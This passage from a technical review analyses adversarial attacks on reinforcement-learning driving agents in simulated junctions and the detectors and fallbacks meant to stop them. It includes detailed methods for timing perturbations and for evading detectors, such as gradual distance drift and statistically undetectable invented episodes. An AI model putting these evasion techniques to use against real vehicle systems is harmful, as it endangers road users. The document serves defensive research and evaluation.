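Here α is the step size, and "clip" limits every entry to the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the bound. Wei and colleagues run 50 iterations with α = ε/50. Starting from zero, these steps add up to at most ε, so the clipping never takes effect, and an entry reaches the bound only if its gradient never changes sign. A larger step size, such as ε/10, would leave room to reverse early steps in the wrong direction, and might produce a stronger attack in the same computing time.

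On the linear policy, BIM and FGSM give the same result when the target action is out of reach, but differ when the target is close. If the clean action is 0 and the target is 0.2, FGSM uses the full perturbation and overshoots to 0.65. BIM moves the action by 0.013 per iteration, reaches the target after about 15 iterations, and then hovers around it.

Overshooting may explain an odd result in *Less is More*. The paper's comparison attack, which used random target actions, caused more collisions with FGSM than with PGD against all four agents (46% versus 39% for the PPO agent, for example). When the targets are random, a method that reaches them precisely produces many mild actions, while FGSM always applies the largest perturbation allowed. Neither method was consistently better with well-chosen targets. PGD did better against the SAC agent (98% versus 88%) but slightly worse against TD3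 and FNI-RL.

The BIM update needs a minus sign because it has to reduce the distance to the target. Wei and colleagues print it correctly. In *Robust Driving Control*, Fan and colleagues define the same distance but print a plus sign, which makes the distance grow. On the linear policy, with a clean action of 0 and full acceleration as the target, their printed formula would produce an action of −0.65, which is strong braking.

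This is probably a misprint, but the high collision rates in that paper do not prove it. An adversary that learns by trial and error could adapt to the wrong sign by choosing full braking as its target to make the car accelerate. Anyone who implements the attack can check the sign by logging J before and after each perturbation, since J should almost always fall.

*Robust Driving Control* also directly tests each agent's sensitivity along its gradient, by shifting five clean observations from an episode both along the gradient and at right angles to it. As expected, the action changed more when the shift was along the gradient. Among the agents without adversarial training, the TD3 agent's action changed least, yet it collided in 76.5% of episodes under the paper's attack at ε = 0.05, compared with 22.3% without an attack. Fan and colleagues conclude that a policy can be locally smooth and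 still not be robust.

This contrast may come partly from the different ways the two experiments limited the size of the perturbation. The sensitivity test limited its total length to 0.1, while the attack could change each entry by up to 0.05. Changing all 26 entries by 0.05 gives a total length of 0.05 × √26, or about 0.25, so the attack's perturbations could be about two and a half times as long as the sensitivity test's, even though the attack's bound looks half as large.

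### Estimating the gradient from queries

An adversary that cannot read the agent's network can estimate the gradient from the network's answers. It raises one entry slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the results:

g_i ≈ [J(s + h·e_i) − J(s − h·e_i)] / 2h

where e_i changes only entry i and h is a small number. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) gives this finite-difference formula for an attack on an agent that manages energy use in an electric delivery vehicle. It takes two queries per entry, so 52 for the left-turn agent. FGSM needs one gradient and therefore 52 queries, while BIM with 50 iterations needs 2,600 for every attacked step. FGSM and BIM use only the signs of the estimates, so moderate errors do no harm unless an entry has almost no effect on the action anyway.

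*Prior Convictions* (2018) points out that, for image classifiers, the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows in proportion to the number of inputs and soon becomes prohibitive. A camera image with a million values would need two million queries for one gradient. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reduces the number for images by looking for pixels with a large effect and then testing mainly their neighbours. An observation of 26 numbers doesn't need this shortcut.

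Another way to save queries is to change all entries at once in a random direction, measure how much the objective changes, and average over several directions. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in highway-env, a lightweight simulator of motorway traffic. A zeroth-order method uses only a function's values, not its gradient. The paper attacked a DQN agent, which chose among five actions such as changing lanes or accelerating, and a DDPG agent, which set its acceleration and steering directly. DDPG is a forerunner of TD3. The attack perturbed the observations at every step and pushed the DQN agent to accelerate and the DDPG agent to accelerate fully while turning right.

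The search ran for up to 100 iterations per step, although most successful perturbations took fewer than 50. Over 100 episodes, the DQN agent's mean reward fell 65%, from 310.6 to 108.2, and the DDPG agent's fell 80%, from 232.8 to 45.4. An adversary can therefore do severe damage without using gradients. It is unclear how many crashes this involved, because the study reports rewards, which also increase when the agent drives faster or keeps to the right-hand lane.

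The method sets no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for size and tuned the search to keep the distortion within 0.2. Even so, the perturbations were fairly large. If positions between −100 and 100 m map to the range −1 to 1, a shift of 0.2 in one position is 20 m.

The paper's printed objective for the DDPG agent measures the distance to the agent's own clean action instead of the target. Minimising it would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the results cannot have come from this formula. The paper also claims to present the first zeroth-order attack on deep reinforcement learning, but *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* had used finite differences for this purpose four years earlier.

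An attack that needs thousands of queries has to run them on a copy of the agent, because a moving car gives the adversary only one action per step. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the adversary intercepts the observation, queries the network through an interface, and sends on the perturbed version. Queries are useful when the copy is sealed, such as a control unit from another car of the same model, since an adversary who has the network's files can compute the gradient directly.

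An adversary without even a sealed copy of the agent can build a substitute and hope that perturbations computed for it also work on the real agent. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* suggests training a new agent in the same simulator. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) instead trains a network to predict the target's actions from a sequence of recent steps, and applies FGSM to that network. The attack can begin only after the adversary has recorded enough steps, but this delay would matter little in the left turn, where the car spends about ten steps approaching the junction.

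Fan and colleagues call the attack in *Less is More* black-box, but they don't mention getting the gradients for FGSM and PGD from queries or a substitute model. In *Sharpening the Spear*, the perturbation formula takes the agent's policy as an input, so that attack is white-box. The experiments in *Less is More* probably used the network's own gradients too. If so, their collision rates apply to an attacker with a full copy of the agent. An attacker using queries could produce nearly the same perturbations with more effort, but one using a substitute model might produce much weaker ones.

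### Why few moments matter

To cause a crash, the adversary has to bring two cars to the same place at the same time. At 13 m/s the ego vehicle crosses a 10 m stretch of the junction in about 0.8 s, so another car has to arrive within that time.

Suppose the agent has slowed to 5 m/s to let a crossing car pass, and a perturbation raises its acceleration by 4.9 m/s². After half a second the agent's car is 0.6 m ahead of where it would have been, after one second 2.5 m, and after two seconds 9.8 m. An attack in the last half second therefore comes too late to move the car into the other's path. An attack long before the junction also usually achieves little, because the agent then receives correct observations again and has time to brake. Attacks are therefore useful mainly in the few seconds before the paths cross, and only when another car is approaching.

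Xiong and Chang note that many attacks on reinforcement-learning agents compute a perturbation for each step independently. An attacker can perturb fewer steps by following a simple fixed schedule. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings, perturbs every n-th observation to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent. In a 30-step left turn, perturbing every tenth step could easily miss the moment when a crossing car is near.

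Other methods time the attack by checking whether some measure passes a threshold. *Less is More*, by Fan and colleagues, describes several from outside driving. Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked when the agent strongly preferred one action, and Li and colleagues refined this by comparing the probabilities of all actions. Sun and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts the next states and attacked when the predicted damage was large enough. Researchers have to design and tune such a measure for each task. A strong preference is also a doubtful sign of danger on the road, since an agent may be just as certain about accelerating on an empty street. The left-turn agent outputs a single acceleration, so it has no separate actions to compare.

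Learning when to attack does not always help. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained adversaries to jam a controller's signals in three tasks and compared them with simple rules. In two tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the learned adversary jammed continuously from the start. It needed 34 and 35 time steps of jamming to crash 95% of episodes, while a rule that jams from the start needed 30. In the third task, which involved a small drone, the learned adversary crashed every episode, while a greedy rule crashed only 58% and needed 2.7 times as much jamming. Learned timing should help in a left turn, because the danger there changes with the traffic.

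### An adversary that learns when to attack

The adversary in *Less is More* is itself a PPO agent. Each step of its training goes as follows.

1. The driving agent's network computes a clean action from the true observation.
2. The adversary receives 28 numbers, which are the 26 entries of the observation, the clean action and the number of attacks left.
3. It outputs a switch value and a target action, both between −1 and 1.
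4. If the switch is positive and attacks remain, FGSM or PGD computes a perturbation towards the target action, and the number of attacks left falls by one.
5. The driving agent acts on the observation it receives. The adversary earns 1 if a collision follows and 0 otherwise.

The adversary can use the clean action, which the agent would take if its observations were unaltered, to decide whether to attack. If the agent is already accelerating into another car's path, no attack is needed. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues tightened the adversary's reward so that a collision counts only if an attack caused it.

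The attack budget makes useful training data scarce. If the adversary uses its last attack at step 12, its outputs have no effect for up to 18 more steps, and it would learn nothing from those steps. Fan and colleagues therefore end a training episode as soon as the adversary has used up its budget.

In the published algorithm, this happens directly after the last attacked step, so the adversary gets no reward for a crash one step later. It therefore has a reason to keep an attack in reserve. This may partly explain why it used only about three attacks per episode when the budget allowed up to ten, although its reward does not penalise extra attacks.

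Even before the budget runs out, the target action matters only at attacked steps. With five attacks in 30 steps, it has no effect in 25 of them, yet ordinary PPO adjusts it at every step. Wei and colleagues therefore give the adversary's network separate outputs for the switch and the target action and train them with separate objectives:

J_total = J_switch + x_t · J_target

Because x_t is 0 at steps without an attack, the target action learns only from steps where it had an effect.

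### How often the attacks cause a collision

Fan and colleagues tested the attack from *Less is More* on four agents, for 100 episodes each. The table shows collision rates with FGSM and, in brackets, the average number of attacked steps. The continuous attack also learns its target actions but perturbs every step. In the last column, the adversary sets the agent's action directly.

| Agent | No attack | Sparse attack | Continuous attack | Action set directly |
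|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

Against the PPO agent, a sparse attack that perturbed about two and a half steps caused collisions in 96% of episodes, compared with 98% for a continuous attack on every step. That difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. Across all four agents, the continuous attack caused collisions in 98% of 400 episodes and the sparse attack in 93%, a larger difference than chance would explain. With PGD, both attacks caused collisions in about 93% of episodes.

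These results do not show how much the learned timing contributes, because none of the comparison attacks perturbs two or three steps at random or regular times with well-chosen target actions. The continuous attack shows only that most of its perturbations were unnecessary. Xiong and Chang's delay attack in CARLA is better evidence, because delays at random steps did no measurable damage while delays at learned steps did. But their adversary also learned which input to delay, so timing may account for only part of the difference.

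*Less is More* does not report ε, but later experiments by the same group show that the collision rate depends strongly on it. In the next table, the rates for continuous attacks come from *Robust Driving Control*, and the others come from Wei and colleagues, who allow at most five attacked steps.

| Attack | ε | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.01 | 58.7% | 0.6% | 34.4% |
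| Continuous | 0.03 | 96.5% | 64.6% | 45.3% |
| Continuous | 0.05 | 99.0% | 93.5% | 76.5% |
| At most five steps | 0.03 | 82.2% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| At most five steps | 0.05 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| At most five steps | 0.07 | 90.0% | 90.8% | 89.5% |

The SAC agent was almost immune at ε = 0.01 but crashed in nearly two thirds of episodes at ε = 0.03. If distances are divided by 200 m, these values correspond to errors of 2 m and 6 m. The PPO agent was already vulnerable at ε = 0.01, though its collision rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Comparing agents at only one value of ε can therefore be misleading. The two studies trained their agents separately, and TD3 agents crashed in 13% to 22% of episodes without an attack, so small differences between the upper and lower halves of the table mean little.

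### Measuring attack efficiency

To compare attacks that use different numbers of steps, Fan and colleagues combine the collision rate and the average number of attacked steps N in one score:

attack efficiency = collision rate × e^(−k·N), with k = 0.05

For the PPO agent, the sparse attack scores 0.96 × e^(−0.05 × 2.51) = 0.85 and the continuous attack 0.98 × e^(−0.05 × 17.42) = 0.41, which match the paper's figures. Fan and colleagues report that the sparse attack is on average 160% more efficient than the continuous one in medium traffic, but recomputing from their collision rates and attack counts gives an average of about 120% over the four agents and both perturbation methods, with a range from 85% to 227%.

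The paper does not justify the value of k, and the score depends heavily on it.

| Attack | Collision rate | Attacked steps | k = 0.01 | k = 0.05 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent, sparse, FGSM | 96% | 2.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| PPO agent, continuous, FGSM | 98% | 17.42 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| SAC agent, sparse, FGSM | 88% | 2.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| SAC agent, sparse, PGD | 98% | 3.38 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

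The sparse attack on the PPO agent beats the continuous one for any k above 0.0014, so their ranking hardly depends on the constant. But the size of the lead varies greatly with k, from 14% at k = 0.01 to 107% at 0.05 and a factor of 19 at 0.2. A claim that one attack is 120% more efficient than another therefore mostly reflects the choice of k.

The ranking can also change with k when two attacks use similar numbers of steps. Against the SAC agent, PGD ranks above FGSM up to k = 0.16 and below it at higher values. The score can also place weak attacks above stronger ones. At k = 0.05, an attack that causes a collision in 45% of episodes with a single perturbed step scores 0.43 and would rank above the continuous attack, which causes a collision in 98%.

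The constant k would have a clear meaning if it were derived from a detector's probability of detecting a perturbed step. If a detector detects each perturbed step independently with probability q, the chance of an attack going undetected for N steps is (1 − q)^N, which equals e^(−k·N) when k = −ln(1 − q). A k of 0.05 corresponds to a detector that detects 4.9% of perturbed steps, and the score is then roughly the chance of causing a crash without being detected. For a specific detector, an experimenter could measure q instead of choosing k. Until q is measured, it is more informative to report the collision rate and the number of attacked steps separately.

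### Learning from earlier attacks

An adversary that is limited to a few attacks and rewarded only for collisions can fail to learn. Early in training it attacks at poor moments and causes no crash, so it receives no reward to learn from. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues address this by training a new adversary to imitate earlier ones.

They first trained adversaries with the method from *Less is More* in several settings and recorded their attacks. They kept only the episodes that ended in a collision, and discarded many of the steps without an attack because these would otherwise have dominated the data. They then used 250,000 recorded samples to train an "expert", a group of networks that predicts what a successful adversary would do in a given situation.

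The new adversary then learns with PPO, but pays a penalty for deviating from the expert. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight

β = η · (R\* − R̄)^k

where R\* is the best possible return, R̄ the adversary's average return in the latest round of training, and η and k are constants (this k is unrelated to the one in the efficiency score). With a reward of 1 per collision, the bracket is simply the share of episodes without a successful attack. If the exponent is 1, the weight falls from 0.9η when 10% of attacks succeed to 0.2η when 80% do.

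The penalty has to decrease over time because the expert is imperfect. Fan and colleagues show that under a fixed penalty the adversary never converges to its best strategy, since it would always gain by moving slightly closer to the expert.

Tests of the method used ε = 0.05, a budget of four attacks, and five training runs for each combination of agent and task. The table gives average collision rates with standard deviations. The fixed penalty is a variant that subtracts the divergence from the adversary's reward and never fades.

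| Task | Agent | No expert | Fixed penalty | Fading penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | PPO | 54.7% ± 9.7 | 53.5% ± 7.0 | 63.7% ± 10.3 |
| Left turn | SAC | 72.3% ± 12.9 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 81.2% ± 3.9 |
| Left turn | TD3 | 39.2% ± 22.9 | 79.8% ± 0.5 | 80.5% ± 0.6 |
| Merging | PPO | 82.5% ± 0.6 | 76.2% ± 5.2 | 82.5% ± 3.1 |
| Merging | SAC | 69.8% ± 4.0 | 68.2% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.5 |
| Merging | TD3 | 65.5% ± 3.3 | 59.7% ± 2.8 | 56.0% ± 5.9 |

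The clearest gain is in the left turn against the TD3 agent. Without an expert, results varied greatly between training runs, so some adversaries evidently learned very little. With an expert, all five adversaries reached about 80%. Keeping the penalty fixed instead of fading it worked almost as well, so the improvement in this case comes from imitation, not from the fading.

In merging, the fading penalty tied with the unguided adversary against the PPO agent, was half a point better against SAC, and was clearly worse against TD3. Averaged over all six pairings of scenario and agent, it raised the collision rate by 8.4 points, but by only 1.8 points if the left turn against TD3 is excluded. The paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms the alternatives is therefore too strong.

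The difference between the tasks is probably due to the expert. Acting alone with the same budget of four attacks, the expert made the PPO agent collide in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. It used an average of 3.9 attacks in the merges, which suggests that it often attacked too early. Raising the budget to seven increased its collision rate in merges to 53%. In merging, the fading penalty did better than the fixed one against PPO and SAC, as expected with a poor expert, but worse against TD3.

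Both the guided and the unguided adversaries trained for 512,000 steps, compared with 12,000 in *Less is More*. If a step lasts one second, that is almost six days of continuous driving against the same agent, and the guided adversary also needs recordings from earlier attacks. The unguided adversary caused collisions in 55% of runs against the PPO agent and its predecessor in 96%, but these rates are not comparable because the agents, the perturbation method and probably ε and the budget differed. Wei and colleagues reached 87% against their PPO agent at the same ε, with one more attack and separate outputs for timing and target action. Results this uneven are a reason to train the adversary several times, with different random seeds, before judging a defence.

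## Detecting manipulated observations

A detector is a component added to an unchanged driving agent to flag manipulated observations. Its miss rate is the share of attacked observations it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean observations it flags. Researchers measure both rates on particular attacks in a particular simulator, so the results may not hold for new attacks. An alarm can prevent a crash only if it triggers a fallback, such as braking, that is safe at that moment.

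A brief search for detectors tested on driving agents in SUMO found attacks but no detectors. Demontis and colleagues know of only two defences of any kind tested on driving tasks, and neither is a detector. Their survey omits a detector that several of them built for motorway driving, so it may omit others too. Most other tests of detectors used CARLA, Atari games or simulated robots, and their error rates may not apply to the left turn.

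### Checking distances against speeds

The simplest detector checks observations against the laws of motion. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 m away, the gap is closing at 12 m/s, and observations arrive every 0.5 s. The next observation should give a distance of 40 − 12 × 0.5 = 34 m. If it gives 44 m, the detector raises an alarm.

The check needs some tolerance because either car may brake or accelerate between observations. If each can do so at up to 7.6 m/s², their relative acceleration can reach 15.2 m/s², and over 0.5 s the distance can differ from the prediction by up to ½ × 15.2 × 0.5² = 1.9 m. Ignoring sensor noise, a tolerance of 2 m covers this difference and still catches an error of 10 m, the largest that ε = 0.05 allows if the program divides distances by 200 m.

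An adversary can stay within the tolerance by building up the error slowly, here by 1 m per observation.

| Time | True distance | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 40 m |
| 0.5 s | 34 m | 35 m |
| 1 s | 28 m | 30 m |
| 1.5 s | 22 m | 25 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 20 m |
| 2.5 s | 10 m | 15 m |
| 3 s | 4 m | 10 m |

If the reported closing speed is still 12 m/s, each distance is only 1 m more than the previous report implies, and the check accepts it. A detector can catch this drift by adding up the deviations, since those caused by ordinary noise mostly cancel out. But the adversary can also report a closing speed of 10 m/s, which matches the distances exactly and leaves no deviations to add up. The car then appears to arrive 0.7 s later than it will, almost as long as the ego vehicle needs to cross its path.

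Even so, a consistency check that also adds up small deviations can weaken an attack without raising an alarm. Under ε = 0.05, the adversary can lower the reported speed by only 0.75 m/s. Distances that match this speed make the car appear just 0.2 s late, compared with 0.8 s for a sudden error of 10 m.

The left-turn observation makes such a check harder because it describes the nearest vehicle in each direction without identifying it. When one car has passed, the next takes its place, and the distance may jump by tens of metres without any attack. The detector would have to track individual vehicles or tolerate these jumps, and an adversary could disguise a false distance as a change of vehicle. If the adversary falsifies a car's distance from the moment it comes into range, the detector has no true earlier value to compare it with.

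### Comparing observations with a learned model

A detector can also learn from clean driving how observations normally change over time. Demontis and colleagues describe a detector by Lin and colleagues that uses a network to predict the next camera image. It then compares the action the agent would take given the predicted image with the action it would take given the received one. In the left turn, it would raise an alarm if the predicted image led to braking and the received image led to acceleration. It would not raise an alarm for perturbations that leave the action unchanged.

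Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that such detectors require the agent to know the full state of its environment. The left-turn agent receives data on only six neighbours, so a car may enter its observation without any earlier sign. Gradual falsification is also a problem, because the detector bases its predictions on observations that the adversary has already altered.

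Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct clean sequences of observations. Because the network was trained only on clean sequences, it should reconstruct manipulated ones badly. The detector flags an observation if any entry differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second network then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one.

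The detectors were tested on five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each controlled by a TD3 or a PPO agent. They classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly and missed fewer than 4% of attacked ones. Without an attack, the agents kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward. Agents can tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 5% in this design because a false alarm only replaces a correct observation with an estimate.

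Xiong and colleagues also tested attacks designed to fool the detector and the second network together. These reduced the defended agents' reward by up to 28% compared with attacks that ignored the defence. But in 23 of 40 combinations of robot, agent and attack, the agent earned more reward against the attack designed to beat the defence. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of fooling several networks at once, some of which behave randomly. An attacker who knows the defence could use the simpler attack whenever it works better, so these attacks were probably not the strongest possible, and the true loss could be larger.

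### Looking inside the agent's network

A perturbation that changes the agent's action also changes the intermediate values its network computes. Pintor and colleagues' detector checks these values for unusual patterns. Their PPO agent drives on a motorway in highway-env, receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and chooses among five actions. The network has two layers of 256 units, so the detector receives 512 values per step, all of which the agent already computes. They fitted eleven standard anomaly-detection methods using only 500 clean steps, each from a different episode.

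The test used 1,000 clean steps and 1,000 steps from attacks that forced the agent to brake constantly, accelerate constantly or keep changing lanes. Eight of the eleven methods reached an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the others scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked step as more unusual than a random clean one, so 1.00 means practically perfect separation.

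These AUC values apply only to the largest perturbation tested, which has a length of 3.0 in observations whose entries are scaled to between 0 and 1. If the observation covers five vehicles, highway-env's default, it has 20 entries, and a typical entry would shift by two thirds of its range. The left-turn perturbations at ε = 0.05 reach a length of only about 0.25. The AUC values therefore don't show how well the detector would identify perturbations as small as those in the SUMO experiments.

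Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look at the shape of the policy's loss around an observation. For an observation s, the loss J(s) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives its preferred action. The detector takes a small step η based on the gradient and compares the new loss with a straight-line prediction:

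L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η]

The difference L measures how the loss curves. It is usually clearly negative for clean observations and higher for manipulated ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute this to the attack's search for a point near the clean observation where the loss for a wrong action is low. A good search would not stop where the loss curves strongly downwards, because a small further step would reduce it sharply. They prove this for an attack that has reached a local minimum of the loss plus a penalty for distance from the clean observation. If the penalty's curvature is at most c, the curvature of the loss at that minimum is at least −c.

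The test needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per observation. In seven Atari games, with a threshold that flagged 1% of clean observations, it detected 69% to 100% of manipulated ones, depending on the game and the attack. It detected over 99% of FGSM perturbations but a smaller share of those from slower methods that search for the smallest change that works.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then designed an attack that also keeps L low, which reduced its effect on the agent by no more than 10%. The detection rate fell to between 38% and 85%. Even at 38% per step, an attack on three steps would raise at least one alarm 76% of the time if detections were independent. The published test works only for agents that choose from a list of actions, so applying it to the left-turn agent, which outputs an acceleration, would require a different loss.

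### Training a detector on known attacks

A detector trained on examples of attacks can get excellent test results, but only on similar attacks. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for cars in CARLA that compares the images from three overlapping cameras with each other and with previous images. It learned to recognise blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that make object detectors report nonexistent objects. On a new route with the same three types of attack, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 ms for each.

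Two comparison methods that look for unusual images without being trained on the attacks detected only the blur attack, and they classified almost all clean images as attacks. AD² therefore probably would not recognise a fourth type of attack, though Sahu and colleagues did not test one.

The detector made no errors on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, if the samples were independent. The cameras deliver 20 images a second, so that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

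Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise makes hard to produce. This is plausible for attacks on camera hardware, but background noise would not protect the left-turn agent from compromised software, which can set every entry in the observation exactly.

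### How false alarms add up

Papers usually give the false-alarm rate per observation, but a driver would notice how often a trip triggers an alarm. If the rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean 30-step episode is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. The last column below gives the chance of at least one false alarm during steps 15 to 20, when the ego vehicle is typically in the middle of the junction.

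| False alarms per step | Clean episodes with an alarm | With an alarm in mid-junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 26% | 6% |
| 5% | 79% | 26% |
| 10% | 96% | 47% |

A detector's false alarms tend to cluster because successive observations are similar. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and 30-step episodes, the share of clean episodes with an alarm could be as low as 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same few episodes, or as high as 30%, if no episode had more than one. Experimenters should therefore measure this share directly.

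Attacks are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. If one episode in 1,000 contains an attack and the detector catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 26% per episode means only about one alarm in 260 is real.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after two flagged observations in a row. If errors are independent, this lowers the share of clean episodes with a false alarm from 26% to about 0.3%. But if the detector flags 70% of attacked observations, the chance of detecting an attack on three consecutive steps falls from 97% to 64%, and the alarm comes at least one step later. An adversary that never attacks two steps in a row would almost always go undetected.

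False alarms can make a detector look effective. Pintor and colleagues tested whether their detector prevents crashes, using a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate. They ended each episode at the first alarm, assuming the car would then stop safely in an emergency lane, and crash rates under attack fell clearly. However, an alarm that went off at random in 10% of steps would also end 86% of episodes before a crash at step 20, and it would stop 98.5% of clean drives over a full 40-step episode. The paper does not report how often the detector stopped clean drives, so it is unclear how many crashes it prevented by detecting attacks.

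### What the car does after an alarm

The car has little time to respond in the left turn, because two or three perturbed steps are usually enough to cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle has again slowed to 5 m/s, and an attack tries to make it accelerate at 4.9 m/s² for three steps of 0.5 s. If the detector flags the first false observation before the agent acts on it, the car can stop within 1.6 m. If it flags nothing until the third, the car has already travelled 7.5 m and reached 9.9 m/s, and it needs another 6.4 m to stop. By then it is probably in the other car's path.

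Braking before the junction is usually safe and delays the car by a few seconds. In the middle of the junction, a car travelling at 13 m/s needs 1.7 s and 11 m to stop, and then stands in the path of crossing traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, false alarms could cause such a stop in about 6% of clean turns. The danger may not show up in a SUMO experiment if the surrounding cars brake for the stopped vehicle. It may often be safer to clear the junction, but the car needs trustworthy data to decide whether to do so.

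If a rule-based controller reads the observation that the adversary has falsified, it may make the same mistake as the agent, so it needs a separate source of data. Too much caution can also keep an agent from finishing its route. Interfuser, one of the agents that Sahu and colleagues attacked in CARLA, has a safety controller and coped better with the attacks than Transfuser, which has none. But when it was not under attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. This was a single run, and Interfuser completed the same route in several runs under attack, so the exact figure means little.

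Handing over to a human driver takes even longer. If the driver needs three seconds to take control, a car at 13 m/s travels 39 m in the meantime and has probably left the junction or crashed.

Demontis and colleagues recommend measuring a detector's response time, how well the system recovers after an attack begins, and the effect of safe stops on traffic. Sahu and colleagues leave the choice of fallback to future work. For the left turn, a useful test would be to switch on the detector and its fallback, then count collisions with and without an attack.

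### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Attackers can also design attacks to avoid detection. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) counts an attack as successful only if it also evades known detectors. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that some attacks evade every detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions.

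Their argument compares the probabilities of all possible sequences of observations and actions with and without the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between these two distributions limits every possible detector. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β per sequence,

α·ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α)·ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL

If the divergence is zero, the left side must also be zero, which requires 1 − β = α. The detector then flags attacked sequences as often as clean ones, so its alarms carry no information. A small divergence also limits detection strictly. With a divergence of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked sequences.

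Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to show that an attack can leave the frequency of each observation unchanged. The same probabilities can describe a junction where a gap in traffic is blocked in one third of cases and clear in two thirds. The adversary makes every blocked gap look clear and half of the clear gaps look blocked. The agent still observes a blocked gap in one third of cases, but it now drives into every gap that is really blocked. A crash would reveal the attack too late to prevent harm.

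Over a longer episode, the false observations also have to fit together. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agent a false starting position, then used the simulator's rules to calculate what would follow from each of its actions, so the agent received a coherent but invented episode. They also trained a less strict attack that keeps the divergence small and the perturbations within a fixed limit.

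The detector in these tests learned how the environment normally behaves and added up deviations from that behaviour over time. Its false-alarm rate was 3% per episode. The table shows the agent's average reward in four standard control tasks and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The standard and nearly undetectable attacks could change the scaled observation by a total length of up to 0.2, and the limit for the fully invented episodes was 1.

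| Task | No attack | Standard attack | Nearly undetectable attack | Invented episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Avoiding detection reduced the damage in every task, though in CartPole the difference was tiny. In a small study, ten people judged 81% of videos of the standard attack suspicious, compared with 32% of videos of the nearly undetectable attack and 34% of videos without any attack.

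Inventing a coherent traffic scene would be harder on the road than in SUMO. The adversary needs control over most of the observation and a good model of how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, and in SUMO it can use the simulator as that model. A bound of ε = 0.05 would rule out most invented scenes because they would differ too much from the real ones. The theoretical limit also assumes that the detector has no other source of information. A second sensor that the adversary cannot manipulate could show that an apparently clear gap is blocked, even if the false observations are consistent.

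## Cleaning observations before the agent acts

A detector can flag an observation as possibly false, but it doesn't recover the actual positions of the other cars. Input purification replaces each received observation with an estimate of the true one, and the driving agent acts on the estimate. The simplest designs leave the trained policy unchanged. Purification treats every observation the same way whether or not an attack is under way, unlike the detect-then-denoise method of Xiong and colleagues.

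The experiments below used simulated robots, simple games, traffic signals and a driving simulator with camera images. None used the left turn in SUMO, so this section's left-turn figures are calculations, not test results.

### How small the remaining error has to be

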